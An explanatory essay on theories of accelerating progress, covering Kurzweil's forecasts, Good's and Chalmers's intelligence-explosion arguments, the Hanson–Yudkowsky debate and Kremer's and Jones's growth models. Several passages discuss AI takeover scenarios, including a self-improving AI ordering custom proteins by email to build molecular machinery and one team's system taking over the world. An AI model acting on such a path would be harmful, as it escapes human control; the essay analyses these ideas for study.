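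Kurzweil had explained that as transistors shrank, twice as many fitted on a chip every two years and each ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled. Part of the slowdown came when clock speeds stopped climbing in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, which largely ended the gain from speed. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over next. Most of the improvement has come instead from graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations side by side on ordinary silicon.

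The shortfall matters for Kurzweil's forecasts of machine intelligence. In 2001 he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that perform 200 calculations per second apiece. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2023. He argued that errors in the estimate would hardly matter, since a brain a thousand times more complex would delay the date by only nine years. That defence assumes the curve holds. If computing power doubles every 18 months instead, a thousandfold error would delay the date by 15 years.

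Moravec's forecast set a lower target and was more accurate. He compared the retina with computer vision programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that its work was equivalent to a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. He forecast that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s, and they did, as far as a graphics chip's calculations can be compared with instructions.

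### Where intelligence comes in

None of Kurzweil's variables stands for intelligence. The closest is V, computing power, because knowledge in the model grows in proportion to it, as if computers did the thinking. That assumption may fit a period when machines do research, but for most of the century the data cover, people did nearly all the design work, and the speed of an adding machine had little effect on how fast they learned.

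In Kurzweil's history, intelligence first appears as a product of the trend. Evolution produced DNA, then nervous systems, then a species with rational thought and an opposable thumb, and that species began to make technology. Human brains have stayed much the same since. Kurzweil writes that "economic imperative" pushes technology forward. He draws on his own speech recognition company, where each slightly more intelligent version of the software sold better than the last. The company could sell the previous version for perhaps a quarter of the current price and could not give away the one before that. Some competitors that fell behind went out of business.

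The fixed capacity of the human brain eventually becomes an obstacle, because people cannot follow change that keeps getting faster. Kurzweil argues in the 2005 book that the shift to machine intelligence "will enable the trend to continue". He expects machines that can do engineering to have access to their own designs and improve them in a cycle that unaided people cannot follow. From then on, intelligence drives the trend as well as resulting from it. But in his account it only keeps the existing trend on schedule, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has challenged him on why much smarter designers would keep to a schedule set by human ones.

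Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. They would make a year "like a millennium". At a million times the intelligence and speed, an hour would bring a century of progress. Both figures are based only on the extra speed, presumably because Kurzweil had no way to say how many ordinary scientists one brilliant scientist is worth. A year at a thousand times the speed is a thousand years of thinking, and an hour at a million times the speed is about 114 years.

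### The forecasts and their critics

Kurzweil has kept the same dates for decades. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, recounts that he forecast in 1999 that AI would reach general human ability in 2029. In his 2005 book, he expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, by the end of the 2020s, and put the singularity in 2045. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates. The 2024 book still emphasises the growth of price-performance but, as *Halfway to the Singularity* notes, gives no numerical forecasts for it.

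In September 2026, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that Kurzweil still stands by his 2029 forecast and expects people who merge with AI to multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reports that he also forecasts that ageing could stop being a one-way process within about a decade.

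AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind Kurzweil's date of 2045. He projects that by the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new machines will then match the computing power of all living human brains, which he puts at 10^26 calculations per second. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy that much, and a year's production will be a billion times more powerful than humanity, which is the point Kurzweil calls the singularity. AI Impacts questions the threshold of a billion, since matching all of humanity every year already sounds disruptive enough. The steps also fit badly with Kurzweil's own formula. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 in 12 to 15 years requires a doubling every five or six months, but the fitted curve still has a doubling time of eight months in 2045.

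Randy Isaac, who headed basic science at IBM, had a simpler explanation for the computing trend. He saw Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals that came true because companies planned for them. Moravec had observed something similar, writing that the post-war pace "became an industry given" and that firms that failed to keep up lost business. Kurzweil replies that the trend began with the machines of the 1890 census, long before anyone could have aimed at it. This is a good answer to the idea that targets created the growth, but they may still have set its pace after 1965, the period that accounts for most of the machines on the charts and all of the one-year doublings.

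Other critics see the law as faith presented as science. Fisher and Severini point out that Kurzweil turned an observation about computer hardware into an account of the direction and purpose of the whole universe. Kurzweil uses words such as "destiny", but he insists that they describe the outcome and play no part in his forecasts, which he says come from studying the growth of technology. The computing curve supports him to the extent that it gave a forecast precise enough to check against prices, although the forecast turned out to be too high.

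Many of his other forecasts are harder to check. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, the science journalist John Rennie complained in 2010 that they "border on the unfalsifiable". In 2005 Kurzweil had said that by 2010 computers would disappear into clothing and the environment. If that meant smartphones and other small devices, Rennie wrote, it had already happened by 2005, and if it meant anything stronger, it was wrong. Kurzweil had also forecast that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and he later maintained that many if not most chips were three-dimensional. A 2008 market survey projected that they would not make up about a quarter of memory chips, and 6% of other chips, until 2015.

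Kurzweil defends his forecasts by arguing that critics pick out a few failures and read them too literally. When the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven forecasts for 2009 that seemed wrong, Kurzweil answered that his 1999 book had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 more would come true within a few years. In his own longer review, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he later counted 147 forecasts for 2009 in the same book. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis as counting 115 of the 147 as correct and another 12 as nearly correct, which together give the often repeated figure of 86%. Such a score depends on who judges the forecasts and how they divide a paragraph into separate forecasts.

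Kurzweil's accuracy on each kind of forecast seems to matter more than his overall score. A commenter on *assessing kurzweil the results*, a discussion of an outside review, concluded that he overestimated how much hardware and biology would change and did much better on software. Rennie reported in 2010 that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought human-level AI by 2029 was highly unrealistic. Kurzweil had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that it would happen, and it now looks like one of his better forecasts. He was less right about the method. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain's design, a view he defended against Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen in *Kurzweil responds* in 2011. But his 2001 essay also mentioned the possibility of training neural networks to understand language and then having them read all of the world's literature, which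 is close to what AI developers did.

The AI forecast held up better than the hardware curve it was based on because nobody runs a leading AI system on $1,000 of equipment. Supercomputers passed 10^16 calculations per second in 2011, a year later than Kurzweil predicted, because governments paid for enormous machines. Moravec had documented an opposite case, from 1960 to 1990. Computers became vastly cheaper, but the cost of the typical machine available to AI researchers fell from $10 million to $10,000, so the power behind an individual AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second.

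## The view that greater intelligence drives faster progress

Kurzweil expects smarter machines to continue a long-running trend, while other writers expect them to break it. These writers argue that because minds design technology, progress will become much faster once technology can produce better minds. Most of them trace the idea to I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers.

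### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. From there his argument takes a single sentence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out the missing steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
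2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. People designed this machine, so it can design one better than itself.
5. The new machine is a better designer than the one that made it, so it can do the same, and so can every machine after it.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out this condition.

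Step 3 is weaker than it looks because Good compared the machine with any one person, whereas thousands of people design a modern computer, using tools and knowledge from earlier generations. A machine that is better than the best engineer might still fail to improve on what all these people produce together. Running many copies of the machine would help, but part of the gain would then come from the number of copies rather than from greater intelligence.

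The series in step 5 never ends, but nothing in the argument determines how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but they did not. He guessed better about the design, expecting the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

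### How much better each machine has to be

Chalmers calls the assumption that fills the gap about size the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than the people who designed it. If the thesis is true, that machine can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, until the 49th machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. If each improvement is instead half the size of the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the machines keep improving forever but never become even 22% more intelligent than people.

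The thesis could also fail because intelligence has a ceiling, or because more intelligent systems need not be better designers. Chalmers acknowledges all three possibilities. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his argument counts a machine as the next in the series only if its intelligence exceeds its designer's by at least a fixed amount. This addresses the logical objection, but a critic can then doubt that the next machine will exist. Chalmers thinks the whole case may depend on whether it will, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on that question.

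A teacher in a Berkeley audience offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument, defining a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Yet people have been teaching teachers for thousands of years without one. Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10% better need not have pupils who teach 10% better, and that the capacity of the brain limits what any teacher can achieve. A defender of Good has to show that machine design differs from teaching in these respects. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds the required growth assumptions scientifically implausible and argues that Chalmers's defence does not rescue them.

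Chalmers also answers people who doubt that intelligence can be measured. The argument needs only some ability that can be used to increase itself, such as skill at programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as skill at science. This removes the need for a unit of intelligence, but someone still has to establish the link, and Chalmers notes that a correlation found among humans may not hold among machines.

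Even if the thesis is true, it yields a fixed percentage gain per generation of machines, which is exponential growth when measured in generations. Growth accelerates in calendar time only if the generations also get shorter. Chalmers therefore distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers shorten the design cycle, and either could happen without the other.

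### Vinge and the three schools

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made intelligence central to the idea of the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he named the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the "precise cause" of the coming change. He described four routes to such intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it was created before 2005 or after 2030.

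Vinge argues that progress will speed up by comparing human thought with evolution. Natural selection tests each solution in the world, over generations. People can imagine what would happen and discard bad ideas at once, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. In Vinge's view, machines that simulate outcomes much faster than people do would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. The comparison is evidence that a new kind of problem-solving can be much faster than an old one, but it is weaker evidence that a machine would make a similar jump by solving problems the human way at higher speed.

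Vinge saw this difficulty. He called a human-like mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog's mind could arrive at any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. Strong superhumanity would take a better mind as well as a faster one. He also wrote that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. Clock speeds did stall at about that time, but computing kept getting cheaper.

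In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing different ideas together into "Singularity paste". He distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so it speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so people can forecast when inventions will arrive |
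| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about the world after that |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, and machines far beyond humans follow quickly |

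Yudkowsky thinks the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Anyone who charts computer prices out to 2099 assumes that people can predict what happens after smarter minds arrive, which the second school denies, and that those minds will keep to the pace set by human engineers, which the third school denies.

### The exchange with Kurzweil

Yudkowsky (2013) recalls in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that he raised this last point with Kurzweil in person in 2001, when he asked about a chart of Moore's law. The chart showed $1,000 buying a computer as powerful as one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all on the same historical trend. Yudkowsky asked why the trend should keep its old pace once there were minds with a billion times the computing power of a human brain.

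Kurzweil answered that such minds were exactly what would keep Moore's law going. He seemed to suggest that improving computers might become harder at the same rate as the minds became better at it. He took the trend as the basic fact, and machine intelligence as whatever the trend needed in order to continue. (Yudkowsky adds that it would be unfair to hold Kurzweil to an answer he made up on the spot.)

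In Yudkowsky's account, each improvement in chips requires more knowledge and better tools than the last, and the pace of improvement depends on how well and how fast engineers think. On this view, the 18-month doubling time is set by human engineers, not by anything about chips themselves, so faster-thinking engineers should produce a faster Moore's law.

### Researchers who run on the computers they design

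Yudkowsky turned the idea into a short calculation. Let y be the time that researchers experience, and suppose that computing speed grows as e^y. For human researchers y is ordinary time, so speed grows exponentially. Now let the researchers be programs running on the newest computers. Their experienced time passes at the speed of those computers:

y′ = e^y

Multiply both sides by e^(−y) and integrate, starting from y = 0 at time t = 0:

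1 − e^(−y) = t

The left side stays below 1 however large y becomes, so the equation holds only until t = 1. Computing speed is e^y = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. This is hyperbolic growth with b = 1. One unit of t is how long human engineers need to multiply speed by e, or about 26 months if they double it every 18 months.

Worked in steps, like the earlier example of a population whose growth rate doubles, the argument gives a later date. The researchers need 18 months for the first doubling. They then run twice as fast and need nine months for the second, 4.5 for the third, and so on:

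18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

The researchers themselves experience no acceleration, because every doubling takes them 18 months of work. Chalmers credits the idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Yudkowsky's 1996 version predicted a singularity by 2021, but he later disowned both the date and the reliance on hardware trends.

The series assumes that research consists only of thinking. Suppose instead that six of the first 18 months go into building and testing the new chips, and that faster thinking cannot shorten this. The doublings then take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, and later ones approach six months. Doublings eventually come almost three times as often as at first, but progress never becomes infinite, and in the long run it is exponential again.

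Fields differ in how much their progress depends on thinking speed rather than equipment. Yudkowsky thinks that astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, because they would still have to wait for telescopes, and that particle physicists depend on accelerators in the same way. Pure mathematics is at the other extreme. Yudkowsky also points out that most laboratories close at night so that their staff can sleep, which would make no sense if equipment were the main constraint.

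The series also assumes that a better computer runs a single program faster. Gains from parallel processing instead let more researchers work at once, and Yudkowsky expects extra researchers to help less than extra speed, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Finally, the series treats every doubling as equally hard. Rising difficulty is easy to add. Let S be computing speed and E the research effort, and suppose that a given percentage improvement takes more effort as S grows:

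S′/S = c·E/S^β

Here c is a constant and β measures how quickly the work gets harder. If the researchers run on the computers, E rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(1−β). With β = 1, difficulty rises exactly as fast as the researchers' speed, so the growth rate stays constant, as Kurzweil suggested. With β below 1 the growth is hyperbolic, and with β above 1 it slows down.

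Yudkowsky argues that if progress became harder fast enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, human engineers could not have achieved exponential growth either. This is true only if their effort was constant, but he notes that Intel put exponentially more money and researcher-hours into each generation of chips. He adds that computing power doubled faster than the investment did. A steady growth rate requires E to grow in step with S^β, so his observation puts β between 0 and 1. In this simple model an explosion still occurs, though the time needed to build and test things would still limit it.

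By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer thought hardware speed would matter much. He expected a machine to improve its own software first and to spread onto existing computers, because a new chip factory takes years to build, while the machine could rewrite its own program in hours.

### The argument from constant brains

The more general argument behind this expectation is that human brains have kept essentially the same size and design throughout recorded history. People used the gains from farming, science and computers to make further discoveries, but could not use them to build larger brains, faster neurons or better ways of thinking. An AI system could use its gains to improve itself in these ways, so Yudkowsky concludes that its growth should be well above the human curve.

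The argument makes a forecast but does not explain past acceleration, since brains that stayed the same cannot have caused it.

People have also reinvested more than the argument suggests. Schooling, writing and computers all increase what one brain can do, and a farming surplus feeds more brains. A defender can reply that none of these changes the brain itself. How much changing it would add depends on how far it is from the best possible design, and Yudkowsky has some evidence on this. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He calculates that physics would allow thought a million times faster, which would fit all the thinking time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing into about 21 hours.

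Yudkowsky also considers the objection that much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may come from thresholds a species crosses only once, such as the ability to pass on knowledge through language. Greater intelligence would then bring no second gain of that size. He replies that people transfer knowledge badly, since they can't copy a skill from one head to another as programs could. Humanity may therefore be only slightly past the threshold, though nobody can tell from growth records whether he is right.

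### A chain reaction in intelligence

Yudkowsky uses the neutron multiplication factor, k, from nuclear physics to ask whether self-improvement would run away or die out. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is 0.5, one extra neutron produces an average of half a neutron, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total, including the first, never exceeds two. If k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially.

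The delay between rounds matters as much as k. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Doubling was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a k of 1.0006, doubling would have taken a tenth of a second.

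For AI, k is the amount of further improvement to which one unit of improvement leads. Yudkowsky describes three cases.

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". In many search problems, each equal step in performance takes many times more computing than the last, so returns grow only with the logarithm of the work put in. A system that invests 1,000 units of work gets back about 6.908 units (using natural logarithms). If it reinvests those, the return rises only to 6.915, and another round adds almost nothing. Chess programs behave like this when only the hardware improves, but better software can also raise their performance. IBM's Deep Blue had a chess rating of about 2,700, and by Yudkowsky's figures a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with a fifth of the computing power.

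A k slightly above 1 produces "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, as a large number of intelligent people reinvested what they gained. On this view, AI joins the process gradually, no single system contributes more than a small part of the total, and growth speeds up without escaping everyone's control.

If k is far above 1 and delays are short, the result is an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system improves itself, without having to wait for new factories, until it can solve hard scientific problems. In Yudkowsky's example, it then works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular machinery. One of these steps has since happened out of order, when DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program rather than a self-improving one, largely solved protein structure prediction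 in 2020. Molecular factories did not follow, so that step alone was less decisive than the example suggests.

A constant k gives exponential growth, however large k is. Growth accelerates in the strict sense only if k rises or the rounds get shorter as the system improves. No one can yet calculate k for AI. Yudkowsky points out that the physicist Enrico Fermi predicted which layer of uranium would start the Chicago reaction because he understood neutrons, while nobody understands intelligence that well.

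### Hanson's replies

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued against Yudkowsky's version since 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from their first debate. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that few developments had ever mattered as much. They disagreed most over whether a single AI system could suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

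Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help improve one another and which keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. He considered the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart the closest real case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had the right technology, detailed foresight and a head start of many years. But the tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving tools, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding. Hanson explained that useful tools take "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

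Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought Engelbart failed where human brains succeeded because of a difference in how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of the competitor itself. Engelbart's team got better tools, but its members' brains stayed the same. This answer is consistent with the constant-brain argument, but it also means that no past failure of self-improving tools can count against the theory.

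In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson argued that large systems of interacting parts tend to improve in small steps, so a system made of many such systems should improve more smoothly, and the world economy most smoothly of all. He applied the same reasoning to minds after a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011. According to the LessWrong discussion *hanson debating yudkowsky jun 2011*, Yudkowsky defended and Hanson opposed the proposition that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had.

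In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his post about the event, Hanson cited Watson, the IBM program that had just won *Jeopardy!*. He argued that powerful minds will owe most of their ability to vast stores of knowledge and computing power, and little to clever design, so one team is unlikely to find a design good enough to take over the world within weeks. A commenter replied that small insights could still come quickly, since the first machine to surpass the best human AI researcher might have ten or a hundred times as many insights a week. In a later interview with AI Impacts, Hanson still stressed the ability to do many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. The AI systems built since 2011 fit his view of where ability comes from fairly well, since they learn from enormous amounts of text and use enormous computing power, but this does not settle how fast such systems could improve one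 another.

The two men also disagreed about method. Hanson argued that it is far too easy to invent new theories about the distant future, so people should test their concepts on familiar cases first. Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, such as "optimization power", which few other analysts had adopted. Hanson preferred to extrapolate from past economic growth, including earlier jumps in the growth rate, though he put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

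Yudkowsky answered with a lesson from economics. For years, high inflation had accompanied low unemployment. When governments tried to exploit this by allowing more inflation, workers and firms changed their expectations and the relationship shifted. The economist Robert Lucas concluded that a forecast has to model what produces a pattern, because the pattern may fail when its causes change. In Yudkowsky's view, replacing human researchers with faster and better ones is such a change. He also objected that people who rely on past patterns choose different ones. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose economic transitions, and another participant in an online discussion chose prophecies of a new world, which have all failed.

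Both warnings seem right, and they limit what either man can claim. Yudkowsky said he could predict a speed-up from his causal account, but not its doubling time. Hanson's record gives numbers, but they depend on whether past causes keep working in the same way.

The two are closer on acceleration itself than the debate suggests. Hanson also expects machine minds to speed up the economy, with output doubling in months or even weeks rather than in about 15 years. In his main scenario, companies run software copies of human brains, which he calls "ems", and can add skilled workers as fast as they can buy computers. The extra growth comes from having more minds, none of which needs to be smarter than a person.

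Yudkowsky thinks this leaves out the most important part. He ranks the gains from more minds lowest, those from larger or faster minds higher, and those from better-designed minds highest, since no number of chimpanzees can do the work of one human scientist. He also cites a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. The team played far better than its best individual members, which suggests that adding people helps. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, and conceded that this made the match much weaker evidence. Hanson answered the broader criticism by saying that every model leaves out important factors, and that omitting smarter minds from his did not mean he thought their effect was small.

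## The view that more people produce faster progress

Hanson's view that more minds alone can speed up growth resembles an argument economists had already used to explain the past. If everyone has a small chance of inventing something, a larger population makes more inventions, and the whole population can use each one. Technology could then have accelerated because the population grew, even if nobody became more intelligent.

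### Why everyone can use the same idea

Economists call a good "rival" if one person's use of it prevents someone else from using it at the same time, as with a pair of boots, and "nonrival" if any number of people can use it at once, as with a recipe for tanning leather. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) contrasts the ability to add with a design. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die, whereas a design can be copied for almost nothing and remains usable after its creator dies.

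Romer imagines a firm whose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. One factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 of them a year. To double production, the firm needs another factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design. If it also doubles the engineering time to 20,000 hours and gets a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories make three times as much storage as the single factory did, although the firm has only doubled its inputs.

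The Stanford economist Charles Jones argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022) that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas. A million workers need a million computers, so their productivity depends on the number of computers per person. But they can all use the same spreadsheet program, which someone has to write only once. Extra people can therefore add to the stock of ideas without leaving less of it for anyone else.

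### Kremer's model

Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this reasoning with an assumption from the English economist Thomas Malthus, that better technology used to produce more people rather than richer ones. Let Y be the world's output, A the level of technology and N the population. Land also matters, but its amount is fixed, so Kremer sets it to 1:

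Y = A·N^α

The exponent α is between 0 and 1, so each additional person adds less output than the one before, because everyone shares the same land. Income per person is Y/N, or A/N^(1−α), which rises as technology improves and falls as the population grows.

When income is above a subsistence level, m, the population grows. When it is below m, the population shrinks. Kremer's simple version assumes that this happens at once, so income always equals m:

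A = m·N^(1−α)

Technology thus determines how many people the land supports. With α at two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. In terms of growth rates, the equation becomes

N′/N = (A′/A)/(1−α)

The last assumption concerns invention. Each person is equally likely to invent something whatever the size of the population, so technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people:

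A′/A = g·N

Here g is the research productivity of one person. Putting this into the previous equation gives

N′/N = [g/(1−α)]·N

The population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. This is hyperbolic growth with b = 1, almost the same curve that von Foerster fitted, but Kremer derives it from assumptions about technology. Individual ability enters his model only through g, which stays constant. A population twice as large contains twice as many people who are "lucky or smart enough" to have a new idea.

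*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) supports the Malthusian assumption. It compared countries before 1500 and found that those with better land and technology had denser populations but not noticeably higher incomes.

### Two tests against history

Kremer first compared population with its growth rate in 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. The table shows some of his figures.

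| Start of period | World population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

On average, population growth was 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. If the pace of technological progress did not depend on population, there should have been no such relationship. The result hardly changed when Kremer dropped the data from before 200 BCE, and three other sets of population estimates gave figures between 0.50 and 0.82. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, but recent periods of fast growth strongly influenced that figure, which fell to 62% when Kremer gave longer periods more weight. The ancient population estimates are also uncertain.

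A close relationship doesn't prove that people caused the acceleration, since technology might have sped itself up, as Kurzweil believes, while population merely followed. Kremer calculated that technology's growth rate would then have to rise with the cube of its level, so a doubling of technology would make it grow eight times as fast. Technology did roughly double in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not increase anywhere near eightfold. Self-reinforcing technology could explain the older data only if the effect had recently become much weaker, which Kremer finds implausible now that inventors rely more on systematic science.

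Kremer's other test uses the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, when rising seas flooded the land bridges and almost entirely cut off several parts of the world from one another. If they all started with similar technology and population density, the largest should have had the most inventors and pulled ahead. The table gives Kremer's estimates for about 1500, just after Columbus's first voyage.

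| Landmass | Area (million km²) | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order as initial population. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, but Europe and Asia were further ahead. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked some of the mainland's tools, including boomerangs and spear-throwers. The population of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four inhabited landmasses would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders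 Island included.

These odds assume that size was the only systematic difference between the landmasses, but the landmasses also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. Five cases are too few to separate these influences.

The model also predicts the order of the regions better than their actual population densities. To reproduce the density of Europe, Asia and Africa, Kremer had to make the effect of population more than six times as strong as in the long-run data. Even then the model predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate. He suggests that ancient populations may have been larger than the data indicate, and that differences in land quality may also have contributed.

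### Why the largest populations did not industrialise first

By Kremer's figures, China had 330 million people in 1800, India had 190 million, and all of Europe had 180 million. Yet the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, which had about ten million.

Kremer replies that his equation applies to the whole area in which ideas can spread, however slowly. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was much richer, because it was better able to use technology from elsewhere. Jones likewise warns against applying such models to one country at a time, since nobody thinks Luxembourg grows only through the work of its own researchers. Britain in 1800 was also using paper, gunpowder and the compass, all Chinese inventions.

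This explains how a small country can have advanced technology, but not why it should be the first to industrialise. To explain that, Kremer allows g to differ between places. People may invent more where they are richer or have better institutions, and crowding could then reduce invention by making them poorer. With α at two-thirds, 10% more people on the same land lowers income by about 3%. Total invention falls only if this drop in income lowers each person's chance of inventing something by more than 9%, so the chance would have to rise faster than the cube of income. In Romer's model, growth depends on the total stock of skills rather than the number of people, and a populous country with too few skilled people may not grow at all.

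These replies make the theory less ambitious. Kremer accepts that over short periods, or between countries, differences in g often matter more than differences in population. His model predicts roughly when progress should speed up in the world as a whole, but not where.

### Jones's equation and the number of researchers

Kremer's simple equation, in which more inventors always mean a higher growth rate, fits the twentieth century badly. Romer and others had built models of modern research with the same property. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrial countries contradicted them, since growth did not speed up as research expanded. He proposed a more general equation:

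A′ = δ·L^λ·A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and A′ is the amount researchers add each year.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ is the productivity of a single researcher.
- λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is 0.75, they produce only 68% more.
- φ is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is positive if old ideas mainly help people find new ones, and negative if earlier researchers have used up the easy discoveries.

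Kremer's simple model is the case in which λ and φ are both 1 and everyone counts as a researcher. Jones argues that φ is below 1. Dividing by A shows what follows:

A′/A = δ·L^λ/A^(1−φ)

As A rises, the bottom of the fraction grows, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. The growth rate stays constant only if the top of the fraction grows as fast as the bottom. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, this happens when

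growth rate of A = λ·n/(1−φ)

For the modern US economy, Jones takes λ as 1 and φ as about −2. With these values, technology grows a third as fast as the number of researchers, so the number of researchers must grow by 3% a year to sustain 1% annual growth in technology.

Long-run growth in this formula does not depend on δ. If every researcher suddenly became twice as productive, progress would double at first, then return to its old pace as the remaining ideas became harder to find. With φ at −2, technology would end up 26% more advanced than it otherwise would have been, but it would grow no faster. Growth would stay faster only if researchers' ability kept increasing.

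Jones considers whether better education could provide such an increase. People could in principle become more skilled by the same percentage every generation, but he sees essentially no evidence for this. Someone whose parents had twice as much skill would have to learn twice as much from each hour of school. People can also spend only a limited number of years in school.

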